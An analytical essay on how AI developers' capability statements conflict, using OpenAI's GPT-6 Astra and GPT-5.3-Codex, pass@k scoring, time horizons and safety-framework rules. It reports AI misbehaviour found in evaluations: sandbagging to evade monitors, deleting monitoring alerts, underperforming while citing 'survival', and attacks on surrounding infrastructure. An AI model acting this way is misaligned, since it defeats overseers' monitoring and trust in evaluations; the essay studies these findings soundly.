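# Inconsistent Assumptions About Model Capabilities Within AI Developers

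## Where an AI developer says what its models can do

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported two scores for its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It scored 39.0% on a newer edition of the test, a figure that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists among OpenAI's results.

Both numbers can be right because they come from different tasks. The original test uses flaws that were already public, and OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included material about them. So its staff built another set from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Someone who reads only the 100% will think that Astra has mastered the skill, while someone who reads only the 39.0% will think that it usually fails.

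Companies that build large AI models make capability statements, which express or imply what a model can or cannot do, in safety rules, test reports, contracts, advertisements and share offerings. People in different departments write them for different readers, and each statement supports some decision, such as how heavily to guard the model, whether to release it, or whether a bank can rely on its answers. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one of those decisions may rest on a mistake. The harder cases involve capability assumptions, which are beliefs about the model that a rule or safeguard depends on and that nobody may have written down.

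### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, even if it usually doesn't do it or its developer doesn't allow it. For example, a model that can write a working attack program still has that capability if it refuses when a user asks for one.

A capability evaluation is a test that estimates what a model can do. SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. noze reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The model and the tasks are the same in both figures, and the eleven-point difference comes from allowing more attempts. This is a form of elicitation that takes little effort. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.

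Testers cannot easily know when they have elicited everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do in real use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

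A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one threshold at the point where a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The protections, called safeguards, can include training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, restricting who gets access, and encrypting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Those percentages measure the safeguard and don't show what either model could do if it complied.

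Time horizon is the term that causes the most confusion. It means the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose programmers need two hours to fix a certain kind of bug, and a model fixes half of such bugs, spending six minutes on each. Its time horizon at a 50% success rate is about two hours, not six minutes. Similarly, a model that takes two days to do a job that a person could finish in an hour has only shown that it can do one-hour tasks.

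Developers and researchers publish both human task times and machine running times, often in the same units. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure has since grown. OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives machine time instead. It reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. More minutes mean a more capable model in the safety report but a slower one in the announcement.

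### The documents and their authors

Developers seldom publish which staff write which documents, so some of what follows is inferred from ordinary corporate practice and from what each writer would be held responsible for.

| Document | Usual writers | Main readers | Decision that rests on it | Safer error for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with leadership's approval | Regulators, researchers, the developer's own teams | When a model needs stronger safeguards | Overstating |
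| System card | Evaluation and safety teams | Outside researchers, press, large customers | Whether the model is fit for release | Overstating, at the price of delay |
| Safety case or risk report | Safety teams | Internal approvers, outside reviewers | Whether to continue training or deploy | Overstating |
| Security plan | Security engineers | Internal staff, auditors | How tightly to guard and isolate the model | Overstating |
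| Usage policy and terms of service | Lawyers and policy staff | Customers, courts | What users may do, and who bears the loss from a wrong answer | Understating reliability |
| Product announcement | Product and marketing staff | Customers, press | Whether to buy | Overstating, within advertising law |
| Investor filing | Finance staff and lawyers | Investors, securities regulators | Whether to buy shares | Neither |

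Safety staff and marketing staff both lean towards high estimates, but for different reasons. For an evaluator, delaying a harmless model by some weeks is a smaller mistake than clearing a dangerous one, which may lead to a catastrophe they have to explain. OpenAI says it has followed this logic by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The company as a whole has a weaker incentive to err on the high side, since a high rating brings expensive safeguards and a later launch.

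In a safety framework, a developer generally describes how a model could cause severe harm, sets the level of ability at which it could do so, tests its models against that level, and commits to certain safeguards for models that reach it. Many developers also promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies. All twelve have measures for deployment and nine set capability thresholds, but only seven commit to eliciting a model's full ability when they test it. Without full elicitation, a test can miss that a model has reached a threshold, which makes the threshold much less useful. Magic and xAI set thresholds without making that commitment.

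Two of the frameworks in that comparison are now out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. In April, Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* with version 3.1 (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes a new class of "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches the older "Critical" levels. It also describes a higher security standard against misuse, with added measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. An analyst who checks a 2026 model against the 2025 text may find a breach, or miss one, only because the rules have changed.

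In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but in September it still applied the April 2025 version to Astra. The framework sets thresholds for some abilities and lists others that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. Long-range autonomy is on that list, and it was central to the dispute over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

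Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation. The two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Two teams using different frameworks could therefore agree about everything a model can do but disagree about whether it poses a severe risk.

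At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. Leadership may accept or reject its advice, and a board committee supervises. More people are involved in the legal framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who can propose changes. It is harder to establish from outside who produces the underlying estimates. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the disbanding of OpenAI's preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

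A system card reports a developer's test results and safety conclusions for one model. It can change after publication, so it helps to give the date when quoting one. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, according to the card's change log. The revisions included a fuller warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

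Safety cases, long used in aviation and nuclear power, are more ambitious. Each is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind already requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before broad deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls them an aspiration and says a framework is in preparation. Anthropic's policy instead provides for risk reports, with rules on publication, redaction and outside review. All of these should be good places to find capability assumptions, because their writers have to state what the argument depends on.

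Security plans are mostly internal because a full account would help an attacker, so outsiders see summaries. The engineers who write the plans have to make assumptions about who might try to steal the model and what the model could do inside the company's own network.

Usage policies contain implicit claims about what a model can do. A ban on using a model to write malware presupposes that the model would be of some help. Terms of service usually emphasize that the model is unreliable. Lawyers include warnings that output may be wrong and that the customer must check it, because someone could sue over a promise of accuracy.

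Product announcements make bolder claims, and the press amplifies them. The Axios headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Yet Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI and that its president was giving a personal opinion. This counts as one company holding two views only if a president at a launch speaks for the company, as most customers will assume.

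An investor filing may contain both a high and a low estimate of what a model can do. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for material falsehoods and omissions in its registration statement. Its lawyers therefore have reason to describe the model's strengths in the account of the business and its failures among the risk factors.

### From a test result to a public claim

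OpenAI has published enough about Astra's hacking ability for readers to follow one estimate of it from the lab to launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

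The chain starts with test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on the newer set. Outside the benchmarks, experts tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks, one of which escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Estimates can already differ at this stage, because the published benchmark results come from a version with special access for security work. A product manager who tests the default version, with its refusals in place, will in good faith reach a lower estimate.

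On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it announced that Astra met that level. The company's position for those 25 days was "may be Critical", and any plan or policy from that period may still use the weaker wording. The decision also required someone to judge that success against the systems tested would carry over to others, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. That judgment seems reasonable for a model this strong, but a more cautious reader of the same evidence could have stayed at "cannot rule out".

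If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. It later judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

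Part of its evidence came from decoy tests that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. In the decoy tests, which ran without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This result shows what Astra tends to do. If an engineer designing the containment takes it as evidence of what Astra can do, the security plan will include a much lower estimate of Astra's capability, which no test result supports.

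On 3 September OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and repeated the Critical rating, with the qualification that the model needs "the right tools and access". That qualification matters a good deal to buyers because OpenAI gave advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first, and warned other users that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to security. Neither the 100% figure nor the 39.0% figure measures what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber can do with Astra.

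## When two statements about capability conflict

Many statements about a model only seem to contradict each other, as Astra's scores of 100% and 39.0% do, but a few really conflict. To tell the difference, a reader needs a definition of capability precise enough to check both statements against.

### The consistency test

It helps to treat a capability as a probability. For a given model, task, and way of running and grading the model, each attempt has some chance of success. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this chance is fixed, though usually unknown. More attempts improve the estimate without changing the chance itself.

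The probability depends on the model version, the task (including what counts as success), the elicitation, the number of attempts allowed, and the date. The date matters even if the version stays the same, because developers change the tools and safeguards around a model. An attack that worked in March may fail in June because someone has fixed the flaw.

Every capability statement limits the probability that a model succeeds at a task under given conditions. "The model can do this" means the probability is at least some level, and "the model cannot do this" means it is at most some much lower level. Two statements conflict only if no probability satisfies both. For the same task and conditions, "at least 50%" and "at most 60%" can both be true, but "at least 50%" and "at most 10%" cannot.

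If the conditions differ, the statements are about different probabilities, and they conflict only given a premise that links those probabilities. A few such premises are true by logic. For example, extra attempts never lower the chance of at least one success, so "fails even with 16 attempts" conflicts with "usually succeeds on the first". Other premises are assumptions about the world that can be wrong.

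The words "can" and "cannot" don't specify how often a model must succeed at a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, uses two cut-offs for the success rate. A task is practically impossible for the model below the first, which is close to zero, and reliably solved above the second. Many tasks fall between the two, where giving the success rate is more useful than saying "can" or "cannot".

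Testers also see only successes and failures, not the probability of success. Milletarì and Kundu warn that zero observed successes do not show a zero chance of success. A model that succeeds on 17% of attempts will fail all 16 attempts in about one of every 20 16-attempt tests, so "it failed every trial" and "it can sometimes do this" can both be true.

### A model with a six-hour time horizon

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task in one attempt is 1/(1 + t/6), where t is the number of hours the task takes a skilled person. At six hours this is 50%, so the model's 50% time horizon is six hours. Suppose also that its attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance that another succeeds.

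| Human time for the task | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 16 succeeds | All 16 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 6 hours | 50% | over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 24 hours | 20% | 97% | practically 0% |
| 96 hours | 6% | 62% | practically 0% |

A "day-long" job here means one that takes 24 hours of human work, though most people would spread it over three working days. The model fails such a job four times out of five. The chance that it fails 16 times in a row is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 97%.

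Suppose three teams describe this model. Marketing staff write that it can do day-long jobs, and lawyers write that it is unreliable at them. Both statements are true. A security engineer writes that it cannot do day-long jobs, which is false for anyone who can retry. The engineer may have understandably concluded this after watching a single attempt fail.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses three attempts and labels these "capability" and "reliability". It reports reliability scores that are one-third to one-half of the capability scores. Giving the number of attempts would be clearer, since a security team and a customer may both say "capability" and mean different scores.

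The gap between the invented model's 50% and 80% horizons is realistic. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. METR expected a ratio of around four between the two horizons for models from the following six months, which matches the invented model's 6 hours and 1.5 hours.

Real success curves are less smooth than the formula. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. For models that were recent in March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. If two teams' figures for one model differ by a third, the only reason may be that they fitted different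 curves.

### What retrying assumes

The 97% figure depends on every attempt at the job having the same 20% chance of success. A 20% average over many jobs isn't enough, because a model might complete one job in five every time and the other four never, and then 16 attempts would solve no more jobs than one. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, since applying the formula to an overall average generally gives a different result.

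Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how large the difference can be. They ran each model 20 times on each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same average.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 58% | 57% |
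| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 360 (71%) | 476 (94%) |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 (46%) | 68 (13%) |
| Tasks never solved | 147 (29%) | 31 (6%) |

Astra tended to solve a task nearly every time or not at all, while Kimi-K3's successes were more scattered, so "Kimi-K3 can do more of these tasks" and "Astra is more dependable" are both true. If Astra had had a 58% chance on every task, it would almost certainly have solved all 507 within 20 attempts. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows the same pattern for Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 69% of single attempts. It passed at least once in eight tries on 87% of tasks and passed all eight on 44%. With a 69% chance on every task, those figures would have been over 99.9% and 5%.

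Independence also fails when one attempt changes the conditions for the next. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, explicitly requires attempts to be independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed setup. Testers can arrange this by resetting everything after each run, as Li and colleagues did. A bank's security team won't reset its network between an intruder's attempts, and after three failed break-ins the team will probably be watching for another.

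Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the attempt that worked. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k for work such as code generation, where a person can pick the best of several outputs. If nobody can tell which of the 16 attempts worked, picking one at random brings the chance of success back down to 20%. If a checker accepts every correct result and one in ten wrong results, taking the first result it accepts works about 71% of the time.

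Good checkers are hard to build for office work. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the model had changed some records and finished cleanly, so the job looked done. An attacker can usually tell which of 16 attempted break-ins succeeded, but a company that hands its bookkeeping to a model may not know which of 16 sets of accounts is right. So pass@k is often the right measure for a security plan, even when it would badly mislead a customer.

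### Three scoring rules in one document

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains three tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI scored each by a different rule. The last column below shows the score each rule would give for a task that a model completes 20% of the time, assuming independent attempts.

| Test | Scoring rule | Result for a task with a 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
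| Professional hacking contests | pass@12, from 16 runs | 93% |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in real web applications) | pass@1, over 3 runs | 20% |
| Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks) | Pass if at least 1 of 16 trials succeeds | A pass, 97% of the time |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and passed 80% of the Cyber Range scenarios. These results don't show that the model is better at attacking web applications than networks, because the two tests are scored differently. CVE-Bench measures how often a typical attempt succeeds, while a Cyber Range scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds once.

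OpenAI mixed the rules because it uses the contests to measure peak ability and CVE-Bench to measure consistency. Consistency matters partly because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. But pass@1 measures consistency imperfectly, since a model that always solves 90% of the flaws and never solves the rest gets the same score as one that solves each flaw 90% of the time.

OpenAI's description of its results is less precise than its scoring rules. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model must control a remote machine over unstable channels. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model it has observed that can "reliably coordinate" this. Staff may have seen many successful runs, but the model needs only one to pass the scenario in the published score. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would pass such a scenario nearly half the time.

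The card also appears to contain a real but minor conflict. In the text, OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only earlier model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token. In the results table, that model fails the scenario and GPT-5.2-Codex passes it. The model, task and scoring rule appear to match, so the two statements cannot both be true. The combined pass rates agree with the table, which suggests an error in the text. However, OpenAI patched the scenario after finding an unintended weakness in it. If the text refers to the older version, the statements describe different tasks and do not conflict.

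### Other apparent conflicts

Product names often cover several versions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Someone who writes only "Claude" could defend either figure. The margins of error are also wide (5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6), so two estimates for a single version can differ a lot without conflicting.

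The model version can also change during a test. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the newer checkpoint, and it had to collect most of its results again.

Different elicitation can produce equally large gaps. METR got its figure of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a similar but not identical set of tasks, the estimate fell below one hour, even though OpenAI also made the model. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that no setup was best throughout, because the ranking changed with the model and the scoring rule.

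A low result can mean that a capability is either latent or absent, a distinction drawn in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026). Better prompting or steering would bring out a latent capability, while an absent one needs further training. If the capability is latent, "it did not do this when we asked" and "it can do this" can both be true.

Two employees could also quote different results from the same test run, and both be correct, if they treat refusals differently. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that refusing doesn't make the model look less capable. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused to answer, or gave only restricted answers to, 30% of the questions, which lowered its published score.

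When two conflicting statements have different dates, often the evidence has changed but the model has not. For example, OpenAI's August and September ratings of Astra were both accurate at the time.

A developer that says "we treat it as capable" is also making a weaker claim than one that says "it is capable". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. In OpenAI's view, strong results on all three hacking tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for that rating. Treating a model as High is consistent with its actual ability being below High, but would conflict with a claim, made on the same date, that OpenAI had ruled out High. OpenAI did say it had ruled out High for the same model's ability to do AI research, but that is a separate capability with its own threshold.

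### Bridging assumptions

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved nothing in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages under realistic constraints, but it passed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's Cyber Range, which also requires attacks in several stages. From these results, two people could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

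Those conclusions conflict only if success in OpenAI's simulated networks implies success in Irregular's scenarios. This is a bridging assumption, a premise that extends a claim about one kind of task to another. The two results describe different probabilities, so both can be true without it. But the two results and the bridging assumption cannot all be true, so if both test results are sound, the assumption is false.

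The evidence suggests that bridging assumptions often fail. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software. In METR's later summary of the findings (2026), horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also observed that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

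Tasks that look alike can differ almost as much. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% at car-insurance tasks, although both involve talking to a customer, following a policy and updating a database.

Newer models still show such gaps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were worse at work requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

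Developers can't avoid bridging assumptions altogether, because direct tests often don't exist. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a choice that became part of the dispute over that model. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for inferring that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for inferring that it has one. If a security team wrongly assumes that a model good at long coding jobs is also good at long attacks, the company pays for protection it didn't need. But the company may face a break-in if the team wrongly assumes that a model that runs a vending machine badly couldn't carry out an attack.

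Some bridging assumptions are only tendencies. For example, a model that is good at coding might be likely, but not guaranteed, to be good at hacking. In that case, a high estimate of its coding ability and a low estimate of its hacking ability are in tension, and someone should look into it, but the estimates do not conflict.

### Can vague statements conflict?

One could object that most real statements are too vague for this test. OpenAI's card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This description gives no task length, success rate or number of attempts, so almost any test result would be compatible with it. If vague statements can never conflict, the test is useful for little besides tables of benchmark scores, and a developer could avoid every conflict by writing less precisely.

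But people act on vague statements, and their decisions usually depend on something fairly definite being true. METR warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The model with the six-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "handles day-long jobs". A customer who plans to run 16 attempts and check them automatically needs a success rate of perhaps 20% per attempt, which the model achieves. A customer who plans to delegate the work and never check it needs about 98%, which the model does not achieve.

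The same developer's security plan might describe the model as "not capable of sustained independent attacks" and therefore leave a test network unmonitored overnight. If the company would accept a 1% chance of a break-in, and the model could make 16 independent attempts before morning, the plan needs each attempt to have a success rate below 0.06%. Assuming that day-long attacks are about as hard for the model as day-long coding jobs, the advertisement and the security plan cannot both be safe to rely on, even though neither contains a number.

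A weakness of this reply is that the analyst now supplies the numbers, which the developer can dispute. The company might accept a 5% risk, or might notice a break-in after three attempts. The fairest method is to read each statement as the weakest claim that would still make sense of the decision based on it. In the overnight example, a 5% risk and only three attempts would still require a success rate below 2% per attempt, far below 20%. Some statements, such as "our most intelligent model yet", support no particular decision, and for those the objection is correct.

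## Long-running autonomous work in OpenAI's safety rules and product claims

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could act alone for long enough to be dangerous inside the company. It found no evidence of this, so it did not apply a set of safeguards that its own rules attach to models with strong hacking ability. That month, OpenAI also advertised how long the model could work without help. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking its rules, in a dispute over where one phrase appeared in a table. The dispute could lead to a legal case because California had just made such rules legally binding.

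### The rule and its disputed condition

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. A model can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, meaning use by its own staff, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard, which an appendix illustrates. These safeguards protect OpenAI from a model that pursues aims the company did not intend.

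The rule is in the last column of a table, and that column does not make it depend on a second ability. OpenAI later relied on a phrase from the column to the left, which describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model that could get past sandboxes and monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

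OpenAI's reading, that the rule applies only to models with both abilities, fits the rule's purpose. The last column is supposed to list safeguards specific to each risk, and misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk involving autonomy. Even a model that hacks well can't do much harm on its own if it loses track of its task after ten minutes.

But in the rest of the framework, a model that crosses a threshold needs the safeguards listed for that threshold, and the High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the then-new text, noted that cyber was the only category to trigger safeguards of this kind. It did so only in passing, but the remark suggests that at least one careful reader took hacking ability to be the trigger. The critics' reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's better explains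 why anyone would want the rule.

The choice between the readings matters less than it seems, because even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the rule by establishing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The appendix that the rule cites lists five claims that can show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and one of them is that the model can't act autonomously.

The two readings place the burden of proof differently. On OpenAI's reading, it must have the safeguards only once it finds long-range autonomy, while the critics' reading requires them unless OpenAI can show that such autonomy is absent or support one of the other claims. According to the appendix, showing that it is absent would take evaluations of long-range autonomy demonstrating that the model cannot act as the threat model describes.

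### What OpenAI reported at release

OpenAI did not have those evaluations and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In the system card of 5 February, OpenAI acknowledged that it also had no threshold for long-range autonomy. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model had this ability or was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company.

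In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the rule's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI therefore handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not show that the model was High in cybersecurity or that it had long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but proceeded as if the model did not have long-range autonomy.

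One can defend the difference because OpenAI had a specific reason for caution about hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the thresholds OpenAI had set on its three hacking tests, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI had no comparable result for autonomy because it had not set a threshold for it, so the missing result is not evidence about how autonomously the model can work.

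At the time of the decision, OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal work for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so actions went ahead without waiting for the checks. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment would require. If the rule applied, OpenAI would have had to improve the monitoring or base its case on something else.

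### Evidence of autonomy in the same card

Much of the card's evidence about hacking also bears on autonomy. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a pass rate of 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The improvement is smaller against the best earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 60%.

Each scenario gives the model an abstract goal and requires it to plan its own approach. In one, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and use that knowledge to break in. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied part of the answer. OpenAI concluded that results across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency".

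Another scenario closely resembles the danger in the framework's risk column. GPT-5.3-Codex set off alerts during a simulated attack, found a key that testers had left exposed by mistake, entered the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. After the testers closed this route, the model kept trying similar ones without success. This shows some of the ability needed to attack OpenAI's monitoring, but not that the model would do so unprompted, because evading defences was its assignment.

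The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, saw it work for much longer. The model was still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis" and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This work spanned many rounds of compaction, in which the system condenses earlier work so the model can continue past the limit of its working memory. OpenAI's summary does not specify how much the government's experts steered the model.

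The security company Irregular found evidence of less autonomy. It allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and chose settings meant to get the best performance from the model. But the model sometimes stopped early, often by requesting hints or giving up against instructions, and Irregular then resumed the session. The model also solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, as the previous section described. A model that must be prompted to continue has less autonomy than the framework's definition suggests, although a short script could send those prompts.

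Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on tests of sabotaging AI research, averaging 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 when taking the best of ten attempts. These were short tasks in which Apollo told the model to commit the sabotage, so they don't measure autonomy. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested partly on this. Apollo also found that the model sometimes answered knowledge questions badly on purpose, in some cases mentioning "optimizing for survival" in its reasoning. Apollo did not report that the model did this on the proxy tests, but if it did, OpenAI would have underestimated its autonomy.

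### How OpenAI advertised the model

On the day of release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) advertised the model's ability to work unaided for long periods. It said the model could build complex games and apps from scratch "over the course of days". In a demonstration, the model improved two games over millions of tokens with only generic follow-up prompts, such as a request to fix a bug. The announcement also reported a score of 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was therefore promoting a large gain on the benchmark family that its safety staff had named as a proxy for long-range autonomy.

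On 23 February, Choi (2026) gave a more detailed example in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an article on OpenAI's site for developers. Choi described giving the model an empty code repository, full access and the job of building a design tool. The model ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool let several people edit a drawing together, comment on it, restore earlier versions and export it as code.

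Choi gave the model three files. The first specified the goals, the limits and what counted as finished. The second divided the work into milestones small enough to complete and check one at a time, and the third contained instructions to run tests after each milestone and repair any failure before moving on. The model recorded its progress and decisions in a fourth file, which it could consult later. Choi called the run "an experiment, not a production rollout" and said the result was neither perfect nor ready for production.

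Choi presented the run alongside METR's research on time horizons, which measures tasks by how long they take people. The run's 25 hours are machine time, though a reader could easily mistake them for the model's time horizon. The same work could take a person much longer. A programmer who wrote 200 finished lines a day would need 150 working days to produce 30,000 lines. This comparison favors the model's output, because its code was unfinished by professional standards.

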